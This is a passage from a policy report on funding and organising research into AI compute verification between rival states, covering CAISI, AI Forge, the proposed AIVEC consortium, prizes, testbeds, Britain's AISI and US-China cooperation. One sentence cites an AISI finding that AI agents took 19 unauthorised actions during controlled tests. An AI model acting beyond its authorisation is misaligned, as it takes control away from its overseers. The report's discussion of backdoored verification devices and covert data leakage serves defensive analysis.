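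CAISI is also small. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research, of which up to $10 million was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and other committees decide each year how much the centre gets. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

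IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and notes that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has suggested $50–100 million. So people with quite different politics think CAISI needs more money, but mostly for testing and advising the government. Obernolte complained that the centre already had too many responsibilities for its budget. If Congress added verification without new money, CAISI would probably put testing first, because companies release new models every few weeks and there is no treaty to verify yet.

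The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a press report that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most of the proposals still call it CAISI.

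IFP thinks CAISI's autonomy and access to a senior official matter more than its size, so moving it closer to the White House could help. But the move would also tie the work more closely to one president, and a two-year hardware project needs managers who stay longer than three months.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is the closest thing to an existing research programme. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced it on 1 June 2026, with CAISI as a partner. University teams will do the research, with access to AI companies' models and computing power, and a nonprofit will run a forum for the universities, companies and government. The announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), gives no budget.

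DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for researchers, lists 15 challenges, none of which covers verification between states. The challenges fall into three areas: interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping it acting as its operator intends) and robustness against attack. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped to choose the topics at a workshop in January.

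The word "verifiable" appears throughout the guide, but there the evidence is for the system's own operator. An army that deploys a model needs to know what the model will do, and it has no reason to deceive itself about which model it installed. In an agreement between two rivals, each side needs evidence about systems the other operates, and the operator may have reason to deceive.

One challenge does overlap with verification. It calls for a complete record of an AI system's history, so that whoever deploys the system knows exactly what is running. The suggested methods include cryptographic signatures and reproducible training processes, and a verifier re-running declared work would need much the same things. Further work would still be needed to prevent a state from forging the records.

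DARPA plans to update the list every six months, so the first update should come in about December 2026. Adding a verification challenge would probably be the US government's quickest option, since the agencies, universities and companies are already working together. The challenge would suit theory and software better than hardware, because university groups rarely build devices that can withstand attack by an intelligence service, and the companies would have to let them take expensive equipment apart.

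### Verification money in the spending bills

Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October without a final budget. Stopgap funding expires on 11 December, and negotiators had not settled the amounts when Stand Up for Science Foundation published *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The House bill includes $725 million for NIST's research programmes, a cut of $119 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CAISI has supporters in Congress, and in April House members (2026) wrote a letter requesting full funding for NIST's AI work. But CAISI would have to grow inside a shrinking institute. Total federal research funding will probably also fall in 2027, although the government has pledged $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

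News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no US funding for AI verification between countries, whether from appropriations, defence authorisation bills or executive orders. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because a few million dollars in a defence bill could easily go unreported and the details of intelligence budgets are secret.

Agencies usually cannot start new programmes on stopgap funding, so even a willing agency may have to wait, though it could still redirect some of the money it has. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) estimates that agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to reliability and security work. For NIST, that would be $2.75–5.5 million of its $55 million, enough for a small team and some servers but not for a programme.

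### AIVEC

IFP's central proposal is the AI Verification Consortium, or AIVEC, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. AIVEC would decide what should be verifiable and by when, make grants to technical teams, and organise the testbeds, prizes and pilot data centre described below. It would also advise US diplomats on what they could realistically ask a rival to accept. IFP does not estimate the consortium's total cost or propose a start date.

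IFP accepts that philanthropists could set up AIVEC without the government, but it wants the government involved for three reasons. Competing AI companies may not work closely together unless the government leads. Only the government can say which claims an international agreement would need. And official backing from the start would make people more confident that the technology is viable.

The point about claims is the strongest. Engineers can build for the wrong rule, as the CORRTEX cable showed for nuclear testing, and the people who might negotiate an agreement are best placed to warn them. The point about companies is also plausible, partly for legal reasons. IFP wants the government to protect companies from antitrust suits when they share intelligence about foreign firms that copy their models. Competitors who met to plan for limits on their own research would probably want similar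 protection.

American involvement might, however, make foreign governments trust the tools less, as IFP concedes in a footnote. IFP says that other governments would ideally take part or at least be able to watch, but that the work is so urgent that a fast start probably matters more than foreign support. That seems right for a testbed or a prize, which Americans can use on their own. Trading foreign support for speed makes much less sense for a device that Chinese operators would have to install, such as a network tap, because it would be useless if Beijing rejected it, no matter how early it was ready.

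AIVEC would also give the companies a large role in designing the tools that might one day check them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about the safety of AI systems already rest entirely on tests that the companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose. AIVEC could avoid repeating this problem by taking hardware and advice from companies but giving them no vote on whether a tool has passed.

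Kraprayoon proposes a similar consortium, led by DARPA and the NSF, for research on AI reliability and security. Companies would contribute computing power and access to their models and keep full commercial rights to the results, which the government could use for any government purpose. A verification consortium's contracts would need to state whether "government purposes" include giving the complete design to a foreign government. If they don't, a supplier could block the inspection that a rival government is most likely to demand.

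### Hardware testbeds

A testbed is a small set of real AI hardware on which engineers can try out verification tools and attack them. IFP considers the lack of access to advanced hardware a major obstacle to building prototypes quickly. Even a single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the rack-scale systems and prototyping cluster priced earlier cost far more. (A rack-scale system is a cabinet of chips wired to work as one machine.)

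AIVEC would coordinate the testbeds and ask AI companies and cloud providers to donate the equipment. Researchers from government, industry and nonprofits would then have direct access, including permission to tamper with components and break them. That permission is the main reason to own a testbed rather than rent chips in a data centre, where researchers can run software but cannot open the casing or splice into the cables.

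Donations would save money and help keep the testbed up to date. But a company may prefer to donate older equipment, and it might set conditions on publishing any weaknesses researchers find. To get unbiased findings about chip security, a government should buy at least some of the chips itself.

### Small prizes

Prizes are legally the simplest of IFP's proposals. The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 lets the head of any federal agency run a prize competition, bring in a nonprofit to administer it and combine public money with private donations. An agency may not favour a company in return for its donation. IFP proposes that CAISI lead the competitions and that philanthropists provide most or all of the money.

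The small prizes would go to whoever solved a well-defined problem, and entrants would get no funding or hardware in advance. One candidate problem is identifying what kind of work a data centre is doing from measurements such as power use and temperature. IFP warns that this may be trivial if the operator isn't hiding anything, so the prize should reward methods that still work when the operator tries to disguise the activity.

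Another candidate is speeding up zero-knowledge proofs. ZPrize, a set of industry-funded competitions that paid out over $4 million, is a useful precedent. Average speed gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times. All the entries are open source.

Those gains give a rough idea of what a prize could achieve. For the system that needed 803 seconds per proof, an 11.3-fold gain would cut the time to 71 seconds, and a 150-fold gain would cut it to about 5 seconds. The calculation itself takes well under a second on the same chip, so even a 150-fold gain would leave proofs too slow to use on every calculation. ZPrize covered different mathematical tasks, so the same gains may not be possible here.

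IFP also suggests a much larger competition in which teams with their own small clusters would try to cheat on mock agreements and catch each other.

### A fully verifiable data centre

Testbeds and prizes would produce separate components, so AIVEC would also coordinate a pilot data centre to show that the components function together, at a reasonable cost, on the kind of work that leading AI companies do. IFP expects that it will take a series of pilots to produce a complete one, and wants intelligence agencies to try to circumvent each one.

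IFP gives no price for a verifiable site, but it quotes RAND's estimate that a data centre secure enough to protect model weights from a hostile state would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million on a larger scale. IFP advises against using one site for both weight protection and verification, because verification devices can give thieves additional ways in. The RAND figures are therefore only weak evidence of what a verifiable site would cost, although a pilot that ran leading models would probably be in the same range.

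Construction should come late in the programme. Most of the components have no working prototype, and a government that started building in 2027 might have to choose a design before anyone had properly tested it against attacks.

### DARPA prototypes and NSF science

IFP wants DARPA to build complete prototypes that would let AI companies prove how they are using their compute without giving away secrets, and cites Project Vela as the precedent. The NSF would pay for the underlying science. Neither recommendation comes with a budget or a deadline. IFP deliberately accepts some overlap with AIVEC. Running several programmes at once would spread the risk, since DARPA knows more about national security, the NSF has wider contacts among scientists, and AIVEC would be closer to the companies.

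The NSF may not need new money to fund AI verification research, because it has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent research organisations that take on problems too expensive or too awkward for a university laboratory. AI verification fits that description well, but it would have to compete with every other field that does. IFP says that the NSF should spend its limited funds elsewhere if philanthropists pay for verification first. Either agency could also use federal small-business research grants to fund companies whose products might eventually sell.

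The NSF can also make small grants quickly. Kraprayoon recommends two of its fast-grant schemes, EAGER and RAPID, and reports that an earlier scheme of this kind produced "transformative" results in more than 10% of its projects. Such grants could be a cheap way to attract chip-security researchers who have never thought about arms control to AI verification, a field of perhaps 50 people.

### Intelligence agencies and chip records

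IFP wants the intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for, much as the agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain. A classified presidential memorandum would set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology targets, and outside AI specialists would help its analysts. IFP does not estimate the cost.

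This is probably the easiest part of the programme to justify to a sceptic, because it needs neither an international agreement nor Chinese cooperation, and the US government would want the information anyway. But the agencies can rarely use the evidence in public without exposing their sources.

Records of chip sales are easier to share. IFP recommends that chip makers record who their customers are and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, use this information to maintain a registry. The Senate's 2027 bill would give the bureau $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. If chip accounting is the most urgent task, the bureau deserves as much attention as CAISI. However, IFP assumes that tighter controls on chip-making equipment will leave virtually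 all production with US chip makers. A registry of American sales would miss any chips China makes for itself, which Beijing would find easiest to hide.

### A national laboratory project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dedicated verification project inside one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which are large, government-owned research sites run by contractors. Some of them work on nuclear weapons. The proposal is part of an unusual scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI. Verification would keep open the option of stopping and making a deal with China if the AI project became too dangerous. But the idea of using a laboratory doesn't depend on that scenario.

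Hastings-Woodhouse suggests Sandia National Laboratories, which already lists "Remote Sensing and Verification" among its research areas. Its staff could study whether energy monitoring would reveal forbidden training runs and how to find undeclared data centres. They know much less about designing AI chips, so the government would sign a defence contract with Nvidia, and could use the Defense Production Act to make the company prioritise it over other work.

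Nvidia would help to develop mechanisms built into the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that about 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing prototypes of a programmable device that will not carry out forbidden work. RAND thinks that chip mechanisms in general may take several years to develop and deploy. Neither the laboratory project nor the Nvidia contract has a cost estimate.

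A chip that refuses to do forbidden work enforces the rule as well as verifying compliance, and a rival would have to install what amounts to an American-designed off switch in its most important computers. Compulsion also has limits, since the Defense Production Act can put a government order ahead of others but can't make Nvidia's best engineers care about the problem.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that verification staff would need less strict security clearances than people who work on the models, since the tools are less sensitive. That is probably true of the designs, which a rival would have to inspect anyway, but not of the attacks, because anyone who works out how to break the security of an Nvidia chip has found a way into American data centres, including those of the armed forces.

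### Comparing the forms of funding

The ratings below are rough judgements, partly because nobody has yet tried most of these forms on AI verification.

| Form | Speed | Secrecy | Access to industry hardware | Independence from AI companies | Credibility abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission agency (CAISI or DARPA) | Medium; needs a budget and staff | Good at DARPA, weaker at CAISI | Medium; depends on company goodwill | Good | Poor, especially for DARPA |
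| National laboratory | Slow to start, steady afterwards | Very good | Medium; through contracts | Good | Poor if it also works on weapons |
| Consortium | Slow to negotiate, then fast | Poor; many members | Very good | Poor | Medium if foreign experts can join |
| Grants | Fast if small | Poor; researchers publish | Poor | Good | Good |
| Prizes | Fast | Poor; public entries | Poor unless the sponsor lends it | Good if judges are independent | Good if designs are open |

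Throughout the table, options that allow more secrecy have less credibility abroad. A government needs secrecy when it looks for weaknesses in chips that its own agencies use, but a foreign government will not install a device whose design it can't examine. This is a good reason to have DARPA or a laboratory study attacks on existing chips, and to leave new designs to grant holders and prize winners who publish everything.

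Mission agencies tend to fail by losing interest. A new director or president has other priorities, and a project with no users is easy to cut. CAISI's year shows how quickly priorities can change, even at an agency that both parties support. DARPA is more stable, but its programmes normally end after a few years. If no other agency has agreed to take over the prototypes by then, they will go unused.

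National laboratories can keep a team together for decades, which suits hardware research, but the team can drift into studying whatever its instruments measure well. Classification makes this worse because few outsiders can see the work and object to it. A rival may also suspect a weapons laboratory of having other motives, as the Soviets did with the explosions planned for Vela.

A consortium is likely to settle for whatever its least willing member will accept. If Nvidia, for example, disliked a tool that required changes to its chips, the members might agree to test power meters for another year instead. This could happen without bad faith, because companies that donate equipment prefer research that doesn't threaten their products. The best protection is separate government funding for the options that members dislike.

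Grants usually produce papers. A university group can show that a method works on one server and move on, leaving nobody responsible for making it work on 10,000. Kraprayoon recommends focused research organisations for technologies with clear milestones. These temporary nonprofits, which have full-time engineers and a single technical goal, would help with this problem. The same memo recommends advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that meets its specification, but these would be premature here because nobody can yet write the specification.

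Prizes fail when the sponsor rewards something easy to measure but unimportant. For example, a team could win the competition for recognising training runs with a method that any determined cheat could quickly defeat. Prizes also attract people who can afford to work unpaid until they win, which rules out most hardware projects. They suit mathematics and software, where an entrant needs little more than a computer.

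### An illustrative first-year budget

The budget below uses IFP's prices to sketch what a first year might cost. For staff, it assumes about $457,000 per post, including equipment and contracts, which is the $84 million in IFP's plan for CAISI divided by 184 posts. That figure was meant for a different kind of work, and using it may double-count some of the hardware.

| Item | Price from the proposals above | Assumption | Cost |
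|---|---|---|---|
| Rack-scale systems | Over $3 million each | Two, at $3 million | $6.0 million |
| Single servers to take apart | Hundreds of thousands of dollars each | Ten, at $300,000 | $3.0 million |
| Power, space and upkeep | None | A quarter of the hardware cost | $2.3 million |
| Engineers and chip-tracing analysts | About $457,000 per post | 30 posts | $13.7 million |
| Small prizes | ZPrize paid over $4 million | The same total | $4.0 million |
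| Paid attack on existing chip security | None | Entire figure | $5.0 million |
| University grants | None | 15, at $200,000 | $3.0 million |
| **Total** | | | **$37.0 million** |

Hiring is the least certain assumption. Thirty posts would equal more than half of IFP's estimate of the whole field, so most recruits would have to come from chip security, networking and export enforcement. If only 15 arrived in the first year, the total would fall to about $30 million. Donated hardware would save up to another $9 million. Replacing the two racks with a $30 million cluster would raise the original total to about $67 million. None of these budgets covers a verifiable data centre, DARPA's full prototypes or intelligence work.

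A $37 million budget is almost four times CAISI's maximum for 2026, so CAISI could not cover it without new money from Congress. It would be sensible for DARPA to run the hardware work and the attacks, the NSF to make the grants, and the Bureau of Industry and Security to employ the analysts. CAISI could then run the prizes and specify what the tools have to prove, which needs few people.

A more cautious government could start by spending just under $10 million on the ten servers and their upkeep, ten engineers, and a $1.5 million attempt to break the chips' existing security features. If the attackers succeeded cheaply, the government would have good reason not to build its other tools on those features, and it would know this before buying any racks.

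## Working with other states, including a rival

Other governments, including a rival's, can also fund verification research. Countries without leading AI companies have to decide what they can usefully contribute, and the United States and China how much of the work to do together.

### A verification team in Britain's AISI

In August 2026 Milton proposed that AISI start a team to work on AI verification. The plan begins with steps that cost almost nothing:

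1. AISI reviews existing verification projects and, if it can, tries to fool them by disguising training as inference.
2. It asks Anthropic and OpenAI which verification projects they most want finished.
3. It makes early grants to companies, charities and universities, perhaps jointly with another funder.
4. It hires engineers of its own, who can call on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for help with attacking and defending computers.
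5. It hosts joint experiments in which companies and other governments test the latest tools.

Meanwhile, ministers would start talks with other governments, aiming for international experiments in 2027. Milton thinks even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead, which is easy to believe given his estimate of how little the world has spent so far.

Milton heads Amodo, an interest he declares, and this affects the details of his plan as well as his enthusiasm for it. His example of a project for AISI to review first is the pilot Amodo is building in Sheffield. He adds that the work could lead to the first public paper on such a scheme with a government partner, which would be very valuable to a small company. AISI could limit the conflict of interest by inviting every project to take part and publishing the failures. IFP thanks Milton for comments on its report, so the British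 and American proposals are not independent of each other.

Milton suggests holding exercises like Britain's mock weapons inspections at Isambard, a national supercomputer in Bristol, and in the AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Isambard would be convenient because the government could let engineers attach devices that a private operator might refuse. But because it is a research machine, an exercise there would show only whether the equipment works, not whether a company or an army could protect its secrets, which was the point of the original inspections. A commercial data centre would be a better test site if its owner agreed.

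### What Britain already pays for

Britain already funds a good deal of related research. Much of the money comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs risky projects. The figures below come from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, *Scaling Trust* and *Scaling Compute*, the hardware strategy of the science ministry (DSIT), *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), and the UK government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

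| Programme | Sum | Purpose | Possible use in verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Using AI to prove that critical software is secure | Trustworthy software for taps and gateways |
| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Letting AI agents negotiate with and verify one another | Methods for parties that distrust each other |
| Scaling Inference Lab | £70 million | Testing new AI hardware in complete racks | A place to try out devices |
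| Hardware Security R&D Programme | £18 million | Making chips more secure, especially their memory | Records that are hard to forge |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly from companies | Making AI act as intended | Little |

None of these programmes has verification between states as its purpose. Judging by its title, the closest British project is the University of Birmingham's *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification*, which ARIA funded from April 2025 to September 2026. Scaling Trust also paid for 14 short exploratory projects last winter. One, at Cambridge, studied supply chain data that outsiders can check cryptographically, which might help trace chips. AISI reports more than £15 million in research grants of its own.

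The first four programmes in the table add up to almost £200 million, about twenty times what Milton asks for, so the cheapest way for Britain to start may be to adapt something it already funds. The Scaling Inference Lab, for example, will have rack-scale hardware. But its purpose is to help start-ups demonstrate new chips, and it would need different rules before researchers could deliberately break equipment there. DSIT also plans a £750 million supercomputer that mixes several kinds of chip. Asking suppliers to leave room for network taps and power meters would cost little if done before the government signs the contracts, but much more afterwards.

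Companies in continental Europe and beyond are also looking for public partners. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project in which Lucid builds the tools and a government-funded institute plans the attacks on them. This split is sensible and suits a country with good security researchers but no large AI companies.

### Whether the research buys influence

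Milton compares Britain with smaller countries that hold an essential part of the AI supply chain. Taiwan has TSMC, the Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, and South Korea has the memory maker SK Hynix. Britain has nothing similar, but he thinks verification could give it "a seat at the table". His evidence is that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

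The comparison with ASML doesn't work very well. The Netherlands has influence because ASML can refuse to sell machines that nobody else can make. A rival state will install a verification device only if it can examine the design, and preferably build its own copies, so Britain would have little to withhold. The same openness weakens Milton's economic argument that British suppliers could become very valuable, unless those suppliers compete on quality and service.

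Expertise can still give a country influence over how an agreement works. The nuclear powers decided whether to have a test ban treaty, but seismologists from Sweden and Norway, which had no nuclear weapons, did a lot to shape its monitoring system. Britain could reasonably hope for similar influence. AISI's work already has some readers in Beijing. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), an article by a researcher at Tsinghua University, opens with AISI's finding that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during controlled tests.

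Britain is not neutral, however. Milton counts AISI's closeness to the NCSC as a strength, and it is one for finding weaknesses. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which works closely with its American counterpart. A Chinese security official would probably distrust a British device almost as much as an American one. If Britain wants Beijing to use the results, it should publish designs early and bring in a less aligned partner, such as Singapore. Ten million pounds is a fair price for understanding verification by the time negotiations start, but it won't give Britain much influence over whether they start.

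### Countries that host the chips

Some states matter to an agreement because of the data centres on their territory. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of compute in other countries. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that it rented in Thailand. If the two rivals in the running example had to declare only the training runs on their own soil, either could avoid the rule by renting chips abroad. So they would need Thailand, or any other country hosting the chips, to report large customers and perhaps admit inspectors.

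IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification and on guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. A network for measuring and evaluating AI already has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. IFP recommends that they also cooperate with similar institutes elsewhere, including China's, and later encourage wider groups of countries to adopt what they develop.

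This is a good use of the network, but its members mostly know about testing models, and Thailand isn't a member. Host countries need more mundane help, such as a standard form for reporting who rents large numbers of chips and a legal basis for letting a foreign inspector into a private building. A government with a small budget could do more by working out these rules with a few host countries than by designing another sensor.

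### Trusting the other side's equipment

Suppose the two rivals agree to put a power meter on the supply cable of each declared data centre. If the verifier builds the meter, the prover has to worry that it contains a hidden microphone or radio. If the prover builds it, the verifier has to worry that it will give low readings during secret training runs. The same problem arises with network taps, cameras and the computers that re-run samples of the data centre's work.

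A device with no radio can still leak secrets through its official output. Suppose a meter reports once an hour and its maker secretly controls the last digit of each reading. Each digit can carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the meter had picked up a 256-bit encryption key, it could send the key to its maker in just over three days. The prover could prevent this by rounding off the last digit before the reading left the building, but the verifier would then get a less precise measurement.

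Each side could install its own meter on the same cable. If the prover's meter gave a falsely low reading, it would not match the verifier's. The gateway described earlier, in which processors from both sides calculate the same hashes, uses the same idea. A second meter would not prevent spying, so the prover would also need to control everything that left the building. Doubling the equipment raises the cost, and the two sides could get into a dispute if their readings drifted apart without any tampering.

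The Open Skies Treaty, which allows members to make unarmed surveillance flights over each other, is a useful precedent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that the country being observed may inspect the aircraft before takeoff to check that it carries only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolution. That country may also supply its own aircraft. The arrangement depends on inspectors being able to check the sensors on the ground, and nobody can check a chip with billions of transistors in the same way.

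#### Open designs

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and offering large bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). This makes it more likely that somebody will notice a backdoor, a hidden way for the system's builder to control or deceive it. Both states could also have their own experts study the full design.

However, an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may value it far more than any bounty, and could keep it secret to cheat once the device is in service. Publishing a design also doesn't prove to the other side that the physical device matches it, since a manufacturer can add something during production. Openness therefore works best for devices simple enough to check against their published designs.

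#### Random choice of units

The maker can deliver more devices than the agreement needs and let the other side's inspectors choose which to take apart and which to install. The maker does not know which ones will be opened, so rigging any of them is risky. The inspectors should not install a device they have opened, because they could have tampered with it.

As an illustration, suppose the maker delivers 20 devices and the other side opens ten at random. If k of the 20 are rigged, the chance that at least one of these is opened is

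1 − C(20 − k, 10) / C(20, 10)

where C(n, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten devices from n.

| Rigged devices among the 20 | Chance of opening at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 98% |

A maker who needs to rig many devices will almost certainly fail, but one who needs only a single rigged meter at an important site has an even chance of avoiding discovery and may think that worthwhile. The table also assumes that inspectors recognise a rigged device when they open it. Opening more devices will not help if all 20 contain the same flaw and the inspectors' instruments cannot detect it.

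#### Joint manufacture

Engineers from both countries could instead build the devices together and watch each other at every step, as Britain and Norway did with their warhead detector. Each side would understand the device better and have fewer chances to add something unnoticed, but each would also learn exactly where the device is weak. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could use joint development to plant a "verification backdoor", which would let it appear to comply when it did not.

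This is practical for a meter, a tamper-evident box or a fibre splitter. It is much less practical for an advanced processor, which takes months to make in a factory that neither government may control. American export controls are also partly meant to stop China from learning how to make such chips. Large shared projects can also be very slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, the international fusion project that includes several rival powers, is nine years behind schedule.

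#### Parallel work with shared tests

The least intrusive option is for countries to develop their own tools separately, agree on common tests and compare the results. No country has to open its laboratories or hand over a design. The Group of Scientific Experts worked roughly like this for nuclear test monitoring.

But the maker of a device can design it to behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced the pollution in the exhaust only during the test. Two states could make this harder by keeping some of the tests secret and repeating them at random after installation. They would still need a way to trust each other's devices before putting either side's device in the other's data centre, so parallel work can only postpone that problem.

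The four methods combine quite well. For a power meter, the two sides could agree on an open design, build it in both countries, exchange random samples and install one meter from each country on every cable. For a modern AI chip, none of the methods gives much assurance, and all four together would probably not be enough against a capable intelligence service. A government that wants a tool that rivals can share should therefore prefer a crude device that both sides can inspect to a precise one that only its maker understands.

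### Research that rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues consider whether working with a rival might do more harm than good. They look at four dangers: the research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They then assess these dangers in four areas of AI safety research.

| Area | Reason to share | Reason for caution |
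|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a claim about an AI system rarely improves the system | Partners may learn about sensitive hardware or plant backdoors |
| Protocols and standards | They mostly write down what both sides already know | States may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Common tools make results easier to compare | Partners could use shared computing power for harmful work |
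| Evaluations | Measuring a model rarely improves it | Some methods reveal how to get better performance on dangerous tasks |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. For verification, their main reason is that a method for proving how much compute a training run used would not help anyone train a better model. Joint development could also give both sides more confidence in the result and ensure that it works with their equipment. They don't rule out sharing infrastructure or evaluations, and suggest that a shared research cluster could demonstrate some of the verification tools.

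American and Chinese scientists already work together a lot, which helps the case for working with a rival. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. There are also precedents for helping a rival with safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

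The good rating for verification covers a broad category, because Bucknall and colleagues use the word to include mathematical proofs about software, checks on audits and watermarks that identify AI-generated pictures. These are easier to share than the methods for checking a rival's compute that an agreement like the one in the running example would need. They say that hardware for checking compute might require deep knowledge of existing chips, and that inspectors could learn about a data centre's security systems. They think devices that work independently of the chip's design could avoid some of these problems, which is another argument for meters and taps over features inside chips.

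The paper's ratings are also judgements about risk, not measurements, and it does not compare the benefits of sharing each area. A government could accept the whole paper and still decide that a joint project was not worth the effort.

Funders should also expect legal obstacles. Universities have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the US Commerce Department's list of controlled items, which includes some encryption software, and nearly every verification tool uses encryption. If the US government wanted its scientists to work with Chinese ones, it would have to give them clear permission first, which would probably help more than another grant scheme.

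### A paper by Chinese and Western authors

On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The forum is a nonprofit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, and the paper's 12 authors come from both groups.

Shih and colleagues think that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. They want governments to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, and they describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Of the tools discussed earlier, human inspections and audits fit the first category, cryptographic evidence about a computation fits the second, and equipment in or around the data centre fits the third.

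How much each side must trust the other's equipment depends on the approach. Inspectors bring little equipment, so the prover worries more about what they see than about what they install. The verifier can trust a zero-knowledge proof regardless of which machine produced it, but these proofs are still too slow for routine use on large models. A certificate signed by a chip is reliable only if the chip is. Equipment fixed to a data centre requires the most trust because it stays there for years. Using several approaches would therefore let two states rely less on any one device, although each approach adds its own costs and information leaks.

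The paper also covers how to carry out research that both sides can trust. It acknowledges that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. Its contributors do not speak for any government. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both this paper and Bucknall's, so the two should not count as fully separate endorsements. But if Chinese and Western scholars can agree on a list of approaches, officials from the two countries can start from that list.

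### Views from China

Chinese officials have been more willing than American officials to present AI talks as an achievement. Zhu reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said after the Beijing summit in May that the two leading AI powers needed to work together. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had not yet issued a matching statement. The White House did describe the dialogue publicly after the September summit.

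Before the September talks, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, set out a fuller case in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"). Xiao (2026) calls continued dialogue a strategic necessity. Xiao accepts that dialogue cannot end the rivalry but thinks it could manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep competition from becoming a crisis. As evidence that views are converging, Xiao cites recent remarks by the heads of Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai about preparing for much more capable AI.

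Xiao also contributed an essay to another report from the same centre, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues), calling AI safety an area where cooperation "still matters". Another contributor, Lu Chuanying, co-wrote the Safe AI Forum paper. So the Chinese scholars who write about this subject in English form a fairly small circle and tend to favour engagement. Their views are useful evidence of what Chinese experts can say in public, but weaker evidence of what the country's security services would accept.

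Chinese regulators have shown much less trust in American hardware. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready to use. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator may have wanted to help Chinese chip makers, but the American proposal for tracking features was real. Washington has similar fears about Chinese equipment, and in 2022 it barred new telecoms gear from Huawei.

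The American proposals contain a conflict between enforcing export controls and preparing for international verification. IFP supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips so that the United States can catch smugglers. IFP describes the method as privacy-preserving and says it could also allow more exports to friendly countries. An international agreement might use almost the same feature to account for chips. But if Washington first imposes it on Chinese customers to enforce export controls, Beijing will have a good reason to reject it later as a form of verification, or to buy Chinese chips that don't have it.

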